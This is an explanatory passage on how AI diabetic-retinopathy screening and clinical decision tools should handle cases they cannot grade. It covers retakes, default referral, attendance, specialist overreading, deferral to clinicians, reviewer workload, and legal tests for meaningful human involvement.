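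Pepplinkhuizen and colleagues tested the effect of repeating recordings. They made 129 Apple Watch recordings of patients before and after treatment for atrial fibrillation, with a 12-lead ECG as the reference. If the watch reported an inconclusive or poor recording, the patient repeated it, for up to three attempts in total. The last column of this table is calculated from the published accuracy rates.

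| Attempt | Recordings | Classified | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 129 | 93 | 90 |
| Second | 32 | 17 | 17 |
| Third | 15 | 4 | 1 |

The second attempt was clearly worthwhile, but three of the four results from the third were wrong. Although four results are too few to estimate an error rate, Pepplinkhuizen and colleagues reasonably advise repeating a recording only once.

Repeating the recording helped mainly when the signal was bad. "Poor recording" results, most of which came from noise or a drifting baseline, fell from 24 to 6 over the three attempts. "Inconclusive" results only fell from 8 to 5. Some of these came from extra heartbeats, which another short recording may well pick up again. A longer recording could help because a few odd beats would affect it less, and a 12-lead ECG would give a doctor much more information.

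### Why more attempts stop helping

Retries solve fewer cases than they would if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. A quarter of the first watch recordings failed (32 of 129). If attempts were independent, about 8 cases would have failed a second time and 2 a third, but 15 failed a second time and 11 a third. The cases that failed once were harder than average, and whatever spoiled the first recording often spoiled the next.

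A cataract has the same effect in eye screening. Suppose a clinic photographs 1,000 people and 300 fail the first attempt. In the independent case, everyone has a 30% chance of failing each attempt. In the shared-cause case, 200 people have a cataract and fail 90% of the time, while the other 800 fail 15% of the time, which also gives 300 first-attempt failures.

Suppose also that a picture taken through a cataract sometimes passes the gate by chance, although the lens still hides much of the retina. If 30% of the people with a cataract have retinopathy, and the software misses half of it in these pictures, the results are:

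| Attempts allowed | No result, independent failures | No result, shared cause | People with a cataract who get a result | Retinopathy missed among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 20 | 3 |
| 2 | 90 | 180 | 38 | 6 |
| 3 | 27 | 149 | 54 | 8 |
| 6 | 1 | 106 | 94 | 14 |

With a shared cause, the second attempt is still useful because it gives a result to 120 more people, 102 of whom have clear lenses. By the fourth attempt, six out of seven new results belong to people with a cataract. Allowing six attempts instead of one raises coverage from 70% to 89%, but also raises the number of missed cases in this group from 3 to 14. A referral after the second or third failure could prevent many of these misses.

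Patients whose eyes remain ungradable may also be sicker than the rest. In the part of the EyeArt trial that Lim and colleagues analysed, 26 of 999 eyes were still ungradable after drops. Eleven of them (42%) had more than mild retinopathy, compared with 20% of the eyes that got a result. The numbers are small, but they are a good reason not to send such patients home.

Eye drops can keep a repeat attempt from failing for the same reason by widening a small pupil, a common cause of failure, but they do not clear a cloudy lens. A sensible rule is therefore to repeat once or twice with the same method, then change the method, and stop when nothing is left to change. The clinic should also record which attempt produced each result, because good overall accuracy can hide poor accuracy in the few results from later attempts.

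### Asking for a missing fact

A language model that works from a written case can ask for more information instead of retaking a picture. Yang and Wu tested this with synthetic patients, revealing 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the evidence about each. The model saw only the revealed facts and was not told whether there were others. If it asked for more, it received a list of the missing facts and could pick only one. It then received the answer from the patient's record and had to diagnose the patient or pass the case to a clinician.

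In eye screening, a retry raises the autonomous decision rate. But giving Qwen the option to ask for more evidence lowered its rate, from 137 diagnoses in 200 cases to 108, of which 78 were correct. Much of the drop came from 25 cases in which Qwen already had all the evidence but asked for more and never reached a decision.

Yang and Wu also checked whether Qwen asked good questions. In the 105 cases where a missing fact was available, they compared the fact Qwen chose with one picked at random:

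| | Fact chosen by Qwen | Random fact |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses made afterwards | 71 | 60 |
| Correct diagnoses | 46 | 40 |
| Share of diagnoses that were correct | 65% | 67% |

Qwen made 11 more diagnoses when it chose the fact than when the fact was picked at random, but five of the extra ones were wrong. The difference could be due to chance, and Yang and Wu tested only one random fact per case. When the chosen and random facts differed, the chosen one led to a better outcome in 16 cases and a worse one in 16. Extra information seems to have made Qwen more likely to answer without making its answers more reliable. Accepting a retaken picture because it finally passed the quality check carries the same risk.

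The counts also imply that Qwen was right in 32 of the 37 diagnoses it made without asking a question (86%), compared with 65% of those it made after asking one. Qwen probably asked about the harder cases, so asking may not have caused the errors. Still, a clinic that lets a model act alone after one more answer should separately measure its accuracy in cases where it asked a question, and may need to send them to a clinician even when the model offers a diagnosis.

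## Referring the patient by default

When every retake has failed, treating "no result" as positive seems safe. Nobody at the office has to interpret the images, and no patient with disease misses a referral just because a cloudy lens made the images ungradable.

Default referral works only if a specialist has room for the extra patients and the patients attend. If the specialist is fully booked, people with detected disease wait longer. If the patients don't attend, default referral has the same effect as no action, although the clinic's records show a referral.

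### The Stanford programme

*AI-Human Hybrid Workflow Enhances Teleophthalmology for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Dow, Khan and colleagues, 2023) compares two periods of Stanford University's screening program for people with diabetes, which runs at five primary care clinics and two endocrinology clinics in the San Francisco Bay Area. For the first 18 months, retina specialists read the retinal photographs remotely. IDx-DR then read them for 12 months, with the same type of camera and largely the same staff.

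The clinics did not use eye drops. Patients sat in a dark room for two minutes with their eyes closed, and a medical assistant then took two pictures of each eye. If the quality of even one picture was too low for IDx-DR, it rejected all four. The assistants could retake the pictures up to four times.

At Stanford, IDx-DR gave no result in 446 of 1,222 encounters, so coverage was 63.5%. (The paper's abstract also gives 62.5%, which doesn't match these counts.) In the pivotal trial, the software reached almost the same coverage on the first undilated pictures alone. Stanford's repeat attempts may have made up for harder patients or less practised staff, but they were not a substitute for dilating the pupils with eye drops.

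The software detected disease in 19.0% of the gradable encounters, or about 147. Under default referral, an ophthalmologist would have to see about 593 patients, or 49% of all encounters. Three in four of these patients would be referred because of image quality. The autonomous closure rate would be about 51%. It was 68% in the trial, where the software detected disease in a larger share of patients but almost everyone got a result.

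For every patient with detected disease, three patients with ungradable images would join the same queue. The Stanford patients who had an in-person examination already waited a median of 53 days for it. Dow and colleagues warn that low gradability can overwhelm referral pathways, confuse patients and make doctors rely less on the system.

Better images reduce the number of patients referred by default. *Targeted Interventions Lead to Quality Improvement in Year 2* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that coverage rose from 62.3% to 71.2% in the programme's second year, after extra staff training and reports on how each clinic used its camera. If the software still flagged 19% of gradable encounters, default referral would send 42% of patients to an ophthalmologist instead of 49%.

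Programmes in which clinicians read the images have the same problem. *Implementation and sustainment of a statewide telemedicine diabetic retinopathy screening network* reports that an American network recommended referral or follow-up after 41% of 13,923 examinations, and 59% of these referrals were for insufficient image quality. In *A 15 month experience with a primary care-based telemedicine screening program*, the figure was 55%.

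### Google's clinics in Thailand

Default referral is hardest to sustain where specialists are scarce. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used Google's retinopathy software. They found that the clinics struggled to take images of the quality the software required.

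According to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review, the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients with rejected images had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or could not easily take time off work. The nurses were frustrated, especially when they thought a rejected image showed a healthy eye. They sometimes lost time trying to retake or edit rejected images.

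Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. Its health ministry wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year, or 2.7 million people. If one in five of them got no result, referring them by default would send each specialist 2,700 extra patients a year, or about 11 every working day. Google's team considered training nurses to use their own judgment in borderline cases and changing the software to handle imperfect images better.

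### What patients without a result turn out to have

The case for giving these patients scarce appointments depends on how many have a disease that needs treatment. Four programmes have followed some of them up:

| Programme | Patients or eyes followed up | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Scotland | 3,567 people at their next screening | 61.6% no retinopathy, 10.0% some retinopathy, 28.4% ungradable again |
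| Pittsburgh | 317 patients seen within a year | 12.6% vision-threatening retinopathy, 36% cataract, 13% glaucoma |
| American Indians and Alaska Natives | 799 patients seen within a year | 2.6% proliferative retinopathy, 2.9% macular oedema (swelling at the centre of the retina) |
| Stanford | 35 eyes that neither IDx-DR nor a specialist could grade | 8.6% more than mild retinopathy |

The Scottish figures come from Looker, Nyangoma and colleagues (2012), in *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland*. Among people graded the second time, 14% had retinopathy, compared with 19% of those graded the first time. This is reassuring, but everyone in the study had only recently been diagnosed with diabetes, so few had had time to develop serious eye disease. The 14% also excludes people whose images failed twice. If they all had retinopathy, the share with retinopathy among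 the 3,567 would be 38% instead of 10%.

In Pittsburgh, patients without a result seemed to be sicker than the rest. Bonilla-Escobar, Eibel and colleagues (2024), in *Follow-up in a point-of-care diabetic retinopathy program in Pittsburgh*, found vision-threatening retinopathy in 12.6% of the patients without a result who attended an eye examination. Among gradable examinations, the share was about 6%. (The paper's discussion gives 18.4% instead of 12.6%, but its table supports 12.6%.) But only a third of the patients without a result attended within a year, and those who had noticed vision problems may have been more likely to go.

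*Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema*, which covers the programme for American Indians and Alaska Natives, concludes that sight-threatening disease was not substantially more common in patients with ungradable images. But another 24% had a diagnosis of retinopathy with no recorded severity. The results from the four programmes do not settle whether an ungradable image is a warning sign of serious retinopathy.

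An ungradable image is a much better warning sign of other eye disease than of retinopathy. In Pittsburgh, 64% of the patients who attended their appointment had some abnormality. *Addressing Technical Failures in a Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Program* (Brennan, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) reports that Ireland's national programme audited 250 failed examinations and found a cataract in 52%. An appointment can therefore be worthwhile for a patient who has no retinopathy, and counting it as a false alarm understates the value of default referral.

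### How many referred patients attend

Attendance after referral varies widely. In a British study, *Cost-effectiveness of digital surveillance clinics with optical coherence tomography*, 37 of 696 patients (5%) referred for signs of disease in the macula did not attend within a year. In the Liberian programme described earlier, about 70% of referred patients never went.

*Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) reviewed six studies that compared attendance after AI screening with attendance under the usual arrangement. Between 35.5% and 89.1% of patients referred after AI screening attended. On average, they were 1.89 times as likely to attend as patients in the comparison groups, although the true ratio could plausibly be from 1.18 to 3.03.

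The 1.89-fold attendance ratio may not hold for patients without a result. Two of the six studies excluded ungradable images, and one had none. The other three counted at least some patients with ungradable images as referrals, but the review gives only a combined attendance rate for each study. Several studies also added reminders, phone calls or patient education, so the software may not explain all of the increase in attendance.

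Bonilla-Escobar and colleagues provide the best separate figures, from a programme in which ophthalmologists read the pictures:

| Reason for referral in Pittsburgh | Attended within six months |
|---|---|
| Vision-threatening retinopathy | 42.2% |
| Suspected glaucoma | 37.5% |
| No result | 24.7% |

By one year, attendance among patients without a result had risen to only 33.8%, despite at least three attempts to phone each patient, followed by a letter. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the researchers could count only visits that appeared in the medical records. Among patients who attended within six months, those without a result took a median of 69 days, compared with 47 for those with vision-threatening retinopathy.

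A plausible explanation is that "we could not read your pictures" sounds less urgent than "you have a disease that threatens your sight". A programme in the Bronx tried to counter this by telling patients without a result to follow up as if it had found severe disease (Dahlan, Suman and colleagues, 2023, *In a Large Healthcare System in the Bronx, Teleretinal Triaging*). Only 35% of all its screened patients saw one of the health system's ophthalmologists within a year, but this figure includes people with normal results, so it cannot show whether the stronger message worked.

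Two Australian studies also used default referral. In the larger one, *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence-based diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, Joseph, Wang and colleagues (2025) enrolled 863 people. The software rated 13.4% of the images ungradable, and human graders 15.6%. Of the patients, 86% were highly satisfied with the system, but satisfaction on the day is a poor predictor of attendance.

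The smaller study, *Real-world artificial intelligence-based opportunistic screening for diabetic retinopathy*, referred 28 people, nine of them for ungradable images. The researchers could reach only 15 of the 28 afterwards, and nine of those 15 had attended a follow-up. The most common reason for not attending was forgetting the advice to go.

### When default referral becomes no follow-up

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, 10% of whom have retinopathy that needs referral. The software gives no result for 100 people, and 10 of them have the disease. It detects 88% of the cases among the other 900. To isolate the effect of default referral, assume that everyone with a "detected" result attends and that a specialist recognises every case among them.

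The last two columns show the share of all diseased people who reach a specialist, first with this 10% abstention rate and then with Stanford's 36.5%.

| Attendance among people without a result | Examined, out of 100 | Not examined | Diseased people reached, 10% abstention | Diseased people reached, 36.5% abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 10 | 88% | 89% |
| 70% | 70 | 30 | 86% | 81% |
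| 50% | 50 | 50 | 84% | 74% |
| 30% | 30 | 70 | 82% | 67% |

When fewer than half of referred patients attend their appointments, most of the people default referral is meant to protect get no follow-up. At Pittsburgh's rates, 75 of every 100 referred patients would still be unexamined after six months, and 66 after a year.

With an abstention rate of 10%, the overall figure falls by only six percentage points as attendance drops from 90% to 30%, because most diseased people got a result. At Stanford's abstention rate, it falls by 22 points. A clinic with high coverage should separately report attendance among patients without a result, because the overall figure can look good even when few of them attend.

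Poor attendance could appear to raise the autonomous closure rate, because no clinician judges the case if a patient with a "detected" result never sees a specialist. The clinic should record such patients as lost to follow-up, not as closed cases.

### Having a specialist read the images first

Stanford also tried an alternative to immediate referral, called overreading, in which a retina specialist read nearly all the image sets that IDx-DR rejected during the AI period. The specialist could interpret 88.1% of them, which raised the share of encounters with a result from 63.5% to 95.6%. The body of the paper gives 91.6% rather than 95.6%. The difference probably reflects a stricter standard, because a panel of specialists judged only 77.7% of the rejected sets interpretable.

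Dow and colleagues also simulated overreading for the "detected" results. In 80 encounters that had an in-person examination for comparison, the share of positive results that were correct rose from 47.7% to 95.5%. Specificity rose from 60.3% to 98.2%, while sensitivity stayed at 95.5%.

The next table shows the estimated workload for all 1,222 encounters. The estimates assume that the specialist finds disease in 5.6% of the rejected sets that can be read, the rate Stanford's readers found in gradable encounters before IDx-DR was introduced, and confirms half of the software's positive results, as in the simulation.

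| | Default referral | Specialist reads rejected images | Specialist reads rejected images and positive results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image sets the specialist reads | 0 | 446 | 593 |
| Patients referred | 593 (49%) | about 222 (18%) | about 149 (12%) |
| Autonomous decision rate | 63.5% | 63.5% | 51% |
| Autonomous closure rate | 51% | 51% | 51% |

Overreading replaces most of the appointments with remote readings, which take far less of a specialist's time. Overreading does not make the software more autonomous, as the last two rows show.

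However, a specialist can clear a diseased patient whom default referral would have sent for an examination. Stanford's panel had a sensitivity of only 69.5% (confidence interval 51% to 88%) when it read gradable images without the software's help. Dow and colleagues describe five encounters in which IDx-DR and the in-person examination found disease but the panel did not. These results are hard to reconcile with the simulation, in which overreading missed no cases, so a clinic should expect it to miss some.

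Whether this matters more than poor attendance depends on the clinic. Of 100 diseased people without a result, a specialist who can read 88 of the image sets and recognises disease in 69.5% of those would refer 61 people for disease and another 12 because their images are still unreadable. The specialist would wrongly clear the other 27.

| Diseased people examined, out of 100 | Default referral | Overreading |
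|---|---|---|
| 95% attendance, as in the British study | 95 | 69 |
| Pittsburgh's attendance at six months | 25 | 29 |

Default referral finds far more disease than overreading where nearly all patients attend and specialists have enough appointments. In a city like Pittsburgh, overreading finds about as much disease with far fewer appointments, because patients attend more often when they know that someone has found disease. This comparison is rough because it combines two programmes and assumes that specialists read rejected images as accurately as gradable ones.

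Overreading can also delay the result. *Artificial Intelligence Improves Patient Follow-Up in a Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Program* (2023), a second paper on the Stanford programme, reports that IDx-DR's results arrived within 48 hours, while overreading took up to seven days. Among patients with a positive result from IDx-DR alone, 69.2% saw an ophthalmologist within 90 days. The share who visited the university's own eye institute was 35.5% with IDx-DR alone and 11.7% with overreading.

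The delay may not explain the whole gap. According to Leigh and colleagues, the overreading group included people with ungradable images, who attended less often in Pittsburgh. A randomised trial in Rwanda, included in their review, isolates the effect of timing better. Of the patients who learned immediately that they needed a referral, 51.5% attended, compared with 39.6% of those who learned three to five days later. The Pittsburgh study, however, found no clear link between attendance and time to the report. A clinic that uses overreading should still aim to finish it before the patient leaves.

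### Booking a repeat

A clinic can also book another screening visit, preferably with something changed, such as eye drops or a different camera. In Scotland, 72% of the people with ungradable images got a grade at their next screening. But the programme's policy was to examine such patients with a slit lamp, a microscope for looking into the eye, so many may have been examined in the meantime, although the results were missing from the central database. The 72% figure therefore does not show that waiting is safe.

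Taking the pictures again is most useful when the cause of the failure can be fixed. In the Irish audit, about a quarter of the failures without a confirmed cataract involved marks on the camera lens, and another quarter involved pupils that had not widened enough. Between 2018 and 2022, the programme took extra pictures, serviced its cameras more often and added a second type of eye drop, and its failure rate fell from 6.6% to 3.5%. A cataract will still be there at the next visit, so patients who have one need a referral straight away. Ireland sends patients with ungradable images to a slit-lamp clinic, which leaves hospital appointments for those who need treatment.

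A repeat screening also depends on the patient coming back, and an informal instruction to try again later is easily forgotten. *Diabetic retinopathy screenings in West Virginia* found that primary care doctors handled ungradable results inconsistently. Some chose to repeat the screening rather than refer the patient, and some patients learned only from their online record that their pictures were ungradable. Before the patient leaves, the office should book the repeat and record that a second failure leads to a referral.

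## Handing the case to a clinician

When the software can't settle a case, a clinician can judge it instead, as at Stanford, where retina specialists read the images that IDx-DR had rejected. Researchers often estimate the accuracy of this arrangement from old cases that the software and clinicians judged separately. They use the software's answer where it was confident and the clinician's answer for the rest. This assumes that clinicians judge a case the same way whether or not an AI system referred it to them.

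### An experiment with 259 clinicians

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2026) with 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states. The clinicians diagnosed and treated cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot meet the body's needs. The 45 cases came from real patients, who could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), any combination of these, or none. The corresponding treatments were antibiotics, diuretics and steroids. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to establish the correct diagnoses.

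Each clinician judged nine cases in an online survey, the first three without AI. For the other six, an AI model scored the likelihood of each condition from 0 to 100. One group of 125 clinicians saw every score. The other 134 clinicians saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of 28 of the 135 scores. About nine in ten of those hidden scores were wrong. Before continuing, this second group had to confirm that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition.

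The table shows how clinicians treated the conditions behind those 28 scores.

| | No AI | Scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the misleading scores prevented the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra omissions. The difference between 62% and 55% accuracy could be due to chance, but the rise in omissions from 31% to 42% was statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues point out that failing to treat respiratory failure may do more harm than giving unneeded treatment for it.

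A simulation that used the clinicians' unaided performance would therefore have overestimated how many patients who needed a treatment would get it after a deferral, predicting 69 out of 100 when the true figure was 58.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations. Some clinicians may have taken "defers to you" to mean that the model had found nothing, despite the comprehension check. The scores still shown for other conditions may also have drawn clinicians' attention away from the one without a score. Clinicians also rated the cases as slightly harder after a deferral than without AI.

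Experience with AI may matter too. Among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice, the omission rate was 13 percentage points higher after a deferral than without AI. Among the others, it was 2 points higher. The researchers did not test whether this gap between the groups was significant, and the experienced group was older and included more physicians.

The experiment has several limitations:

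- The clinicians treated written cases, so no patient could be harmed by a hasty answer.
- The researchers chose which scores to withhold by using the correct diagnoses. A real confidence gate doesn't have these, so it would let some wrong scores through and withhold more correct ones.
- The cases without AI always came first. Omissions were about equally common in both AI groups, so some of the rise could be due to tiredness or haste later in the survey.

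The results are therefore good evidence that an abstention can change a clinician's judgment, but they do not predict the size of the effect in a particular hospital.

### Why deferral helped in an earlier experiment

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) found that telling people about a deferral made them more accurate. The researchers asked 198 people recruited online to look for animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Each person judged 80 photographs that an AI model had deferred because its score was uncertain. The researchers varied the message shown with each photograph. The last two figures in this table are calculated from the published averages.

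| Message | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | 56% to 57% |
| Both | about 59% |

Bondi and colleagues think people concentrated harder when they knew the model had deferred, because they inferred that the photograph was difficult. The researchers did not record how long people spent on each photograph, so they could not check this.

In the Serengeti experiment, there was only one question, so when the model deferred, nothing else on the screen could distract people. In the hospital experiment, the model withheld one or more of three scores and displayed the rest. Jabbour and colleagues argue that this difference is why findings from single-question tasks may not apply to theirs.

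The comparisons also differ. Participants in the Serengeti experiment already knew about the model and its deferrals when they judged photographs without a message. The experiment therefore shows that announcing a deferral is better than not announcing it, but it does not compare deferral with a workflow that has no AI. Its main results also combine both kinds of error, so a shift from false alarms to misses, like the one among the clinicians, might not show up in them.

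Software that looks only for diabetic retinopathy is more like the Serengeti task, while software that reports many findings on a chest X-ray is more like the hospital one. If the chest X-ray software withholds its answer on one finding, the clinic could require the reader to record a judgment on that finding before seeing the software's other findings. This suggestion follows from the explanation about attention, but neither experiment tested it.

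### What the reviewer should see

When the software defers a case, it can send the clinician only a request to read it, or it can include its reason for abstaining or the score it withheld.

The Serengeti experiment gives some evidence against showing the score. Seeing the model's prediction without a deferral message raised people's accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the model was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the model was wrong. People were more easily misled because the photographs the model got wrong were also hard for them.

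However, the researchers had chosen the photographs so that the model was right about exactly half. Among all the photographs it deferred, it was right about 57.7%. With that mix, showing the prediction would have lowered accuracy by only about 0.7 points. If a is the share of deferred cases in which the model is right, showing the prediction helps when:

5.1 × a > 8.7 × (1 − a)

This is true when a is above 63%. That figure applies only to these people and photographs, but a clinic that records withheld answers to test its confidence gate could use them to calculate its own.

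Neither experiment tested telling the reviewer why the system deferred. A reason should help the reviewer decide what to do, because a blurred picture may need a retake while a borderline score needs a careful second look. It could also make clearer that a deferral does not mean "no disease". But some reasons reveal the system's prediction. "Possible small haemorrhage, low confidence" is in effect a diagnosis, and may influence the reviewer as much as a score would.

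A sensible starting point, until someone tests it, is to match the message to the cause:

| Cause of the handover | What to tell the reviewer | What to do with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Poor image | Which picture failed, and whether it was dark, blurred or badly framed | Hide it, because the software may have missed what the blur conceals |
| Uncertain score | Which disease the software could not decide on | Hide it until the reviewer has recorded a judgment |
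| Patient outside the intended use | Which condition the patient did not meet | Hide it, because nobody has tested the software on such patients |
| Confident "detected" result that needs confirmation | That the software flagged the case | Show it after a first reading, with the location of the suspected disease |

The last row resembles the breast-screening design that Leibig and colleagues tested, in which radiologists saw a warning only after they had cleared a suspicious mammogram.

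### Deferred cases are harder than average

A confidence gate is designed to select difficult cases. In the Serengeti data, the model was right about 97.8% of the photographs it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred. People found the deferred photographs hard too. In the data that Bondi and colleagues used to tune the system, individual volunteers were right about 96.1% of photographs. In the experiment, participants were right about 61.9%, even with the most helpful message. The participants and volunteers were different people, and the researchers had included extra photographs in the experiment that the model got wrong, but neither difference is likely to explain such a large gap.

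The overlap between human and machine errors makes this worse, because participants were less reliable on the cases where the model needed correcting. Without seeing a prediction, they were right about 66.3% of the photographs the model had classified correctly, but only 50.5% of those it had got wrong, which is no better than guessing.

A clinic that relies on a reader's average accuracy will therefore overestimate how safe it is to defer cases to that reader. Suppose a reader catches 90% of disease across all cases, and the software defers 20 of every 100 diseased patients. The clinic would expect the reader to catch 18 of those 20. But the reader might catch 97.5% of disease in the easier cases and 60% in the deferred ones, which still averages 90% across all 100 patients. The reader would then catch only 12 of the 20 and miss eight instead of two.

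To avoid this error, the clinic should measure the reader's accuracy on deferred cases alone, by comparing a sample of the readings with a full examination. The sample should include cases the reader cleared, or the clinic will not find the ones the reader missed.

### When the reviewer cannot grade the case either

A clinician may also find the images ungradable, and clinicians disagree about which images those are. Liu, Rajamanickam and colleagues (2019), in *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers*, gave the same 100 sets of retinal photographs to an optometrist, a general ophthalmologist and a retina specialist, who had all completed the same training course. Ten of the sets were duplicates, which tested whether each reader would give the same answer twice.

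| | Optometrist | General ophthalmologist | Retina specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets judged ungradable | 17% | 27% | 3% |
| Duplicates with the same verdict on gradability | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The study had only one reader from each profession, so these rates do not show that retina specialists in general reject fewer images. Nobody examined the patients in person for comparison, so the rates also do not show that this specialist was right to reject fewer. The specialist may have read some images that were too poor to rule out disease.

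The readers agreed more about retinopathy when the images were good. On the 65 sets that all three considered gradable, each pair of readers agreed 83% to 92% of the time on whether retinopathy was present. Clinicians are therefore most likely to disagree about poor images, which are the ones a quality gate sends them.

The choice of reviewer can greatly change the number of referrals. If a clinic sent 40 cases a day for review, a reader who rejected 3% of them would leave about one patient a day without a result, while one who rejected 27% would leave about 11. The real numbers would probably be higher, because the study used photographs from an ordinary screening programme rather than ones that software had already rejected.

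Liu and colleagues recommend better training with standard criteria for gradability. The clinic also needs a rule for images the reviewer cannot grade, such as automatic referral. Without one, the patient can drop out of the workflow after two failed assessments, even though the software and the clinician both followed the clinic's procedure.

### How many cases reviewers can read

Suppose a clinic screens 200 patients a day and its clinicians have time to review 40 cases. If the system abstains on 5% of patients, the clinicians receive 10 cases and can read them all. If it abstains on 36%, close to Stanford's rate, they receive 72 and leave 32 unread each day. After 20 working days, 640 cases are waiting, and clearing them would take 16 days even if no new ones arrived.

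The clinic would have problems before its abstention rate reached the apparent limit of 20%. At 18%, the average is 36 cases a day, but chance alone would push the number above 40 on about one day in five. Clinicians may also have to confirm positive results. In the hypothetical office described earlier, the software detected disease in 17% of patients and gave no result for 5%. If clinicians had to read both groups, 200 patients a day would produce 44 reviews.

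Deferred cases also take longer. Bondi and colleagues estimate that a person needs one second for an easy photograph and 5 to 10 seconds for a difficult one. They calculate that deferring only about 1,000 of 109,000 photographs a month would reduce human work from 302 hours to 3. But they reach 302 hours by allowing 10 seconds for every photograph. If the easy ones take one second each, reading everything would take about 33 hours, and the hardest 1% of photographs would account for about 9% of the work. If a clinic measured its capacity of 40 cases a day on ordinary cases and deferred ones took twice as long, it could review only 20 deferred cases a day, and the limit would fall to 10%.

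An overloaded clinic may be tempted to let the software accept poorer images. To cut daily reviews from 72 to 40, the clinic would have to let the software decide 32 more cases a day that it now rejects. The autonomous decision rate would rise from 64% to 80%, which could look like progress even though neither the camera nor the software had improved. If 10% of those 32 patients had retinopathy and the software missed half of them, it would wrongly clear about eight people a week.

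The clinicians could also read faster. If 40 reviews take four hours, each gets six minutes. If they fit 72 into the same time, each gets three minutes and 20 seconds, even though these are the hardest cases.

The clearest evidence of what people do under this pressure comes from recruitment, not medicine. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, studied employers whose software scores job applicants. Its report, *Meaningful human involvement*, says that employers expected managers to review the scores and make the decisions themselves. But when there were many applications, managers concentrated on the high scorers and often rejected the low scorers after little more than a glance. *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), from the Dutch regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, also warns that time pressure can hamper human reviewers.

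In a clinic, the equivalent risk would be that doctors study the flagged cases but skim those marked "not detected", even though any cases of disease the system missed would be among them.

A clinic can decide in advance what happens when the queue is full. It could refer the extra patients by default, photograph fewer people that day or pay for outside readers. Whatever it chooses, it should track the age of the oldest unread case, because an average waiting time can hide a few patients who have waited for weeks. Some deferral algorithms also account for the reviewer's workload or fatigue.

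### When a review is real

A workflow chart may show a clinician approving every result when the clinician does little more than click a button. In the second hypothetical office, a physician checks the images behind each of the 780 "not detected" results, so the autonomous decision rate is 17%. If the physician approves all 780 without really looking, the patients get the same care as in the first office, where the rate is 95%, and the office's effective autonomy is much higher than 17%.

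The rate of agreement alone is not enough to tell whether reviewers read carefully or agree out of habit. At 10% prevalence, about 98.5% of the software's "not detected" results are right, so a perfect reviewer would agree with 98.5% of them, and a reviewer who approved them all without looking would agree with 100%. At the Spanish hospital described earlier, general practitioners agreed with at least 94.6% of the proposals not to refer, which could result from either careful reading or habit.

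Two tests are more informative. The clinic can hide the software's result in a random sample of cases and measure how much less often the reviewer then agrees with it. In the Serengeti experiment, people agreed with the model 8 percentage points more often when they could see its prediction, and the effect was larger when they were unsure. The clinic can also mix in old cases that the software is known to have missed and count how many the reviewer catches when shown the software's wrong result.

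The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a similar problem in a case about credit. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A woman challenged SCHUFA after a lender refused her application. The company replied that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and are based solely on automated processing. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, companies could avoid the rule by having one calculate the score and another act on it.

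Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the court relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The same score might therefore not count as a decision if lenders often disregarded it. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* notes that the German court still had to establish how much the score had mattered in this woman's case.

By analogy, a diagnostic score could count as the decision if clinicians almost always follow it, whoever signs the report. The legal status of the same software would then depend on how people use it, which supports the claim that autonomy depends on the workflow. But the judgment concerns credit, and a court might give more weight to a doctor's professional duties. If Article 22 did apply, the rules would be stricter than for a loan, because decisions based on health data require the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves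 a substantial public interest.

Since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, British law has defined a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". In *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the regulator, the ICO, says that for involvement to be meaningful, the reviewer needs the training to understand the system and the authority to change its result, and must consider the relevant data for every person. The guidance lists effects on health among those that can make a decision significant.

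The table applies these criteria to an eye clinic.

| Human involvement | Is it meaningful under the draft guidance? |
|---|---|
| An assistant takes the pictures | No, because the assistant only supplies the input |
| Doctors help to choose the threshold | No, because this happens before any patient arrives |
| A clinician audits a random 10% of cleared patients | Not for the 90% whom nobody checks |
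| A clinician reads the images after the patient has acted on the result | No, because it is too late to change the decision |
| A trained clinician reads the images before the result goes out and can overrule it | Yes, if the clinician really assesses the case |

The audits discussed earlier can therefore improve safety without making the decisions any less automated. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes this guidance as a consultation draft, and in November 2026 ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still called the regulator's guidance on automated decisions "forthcoming".

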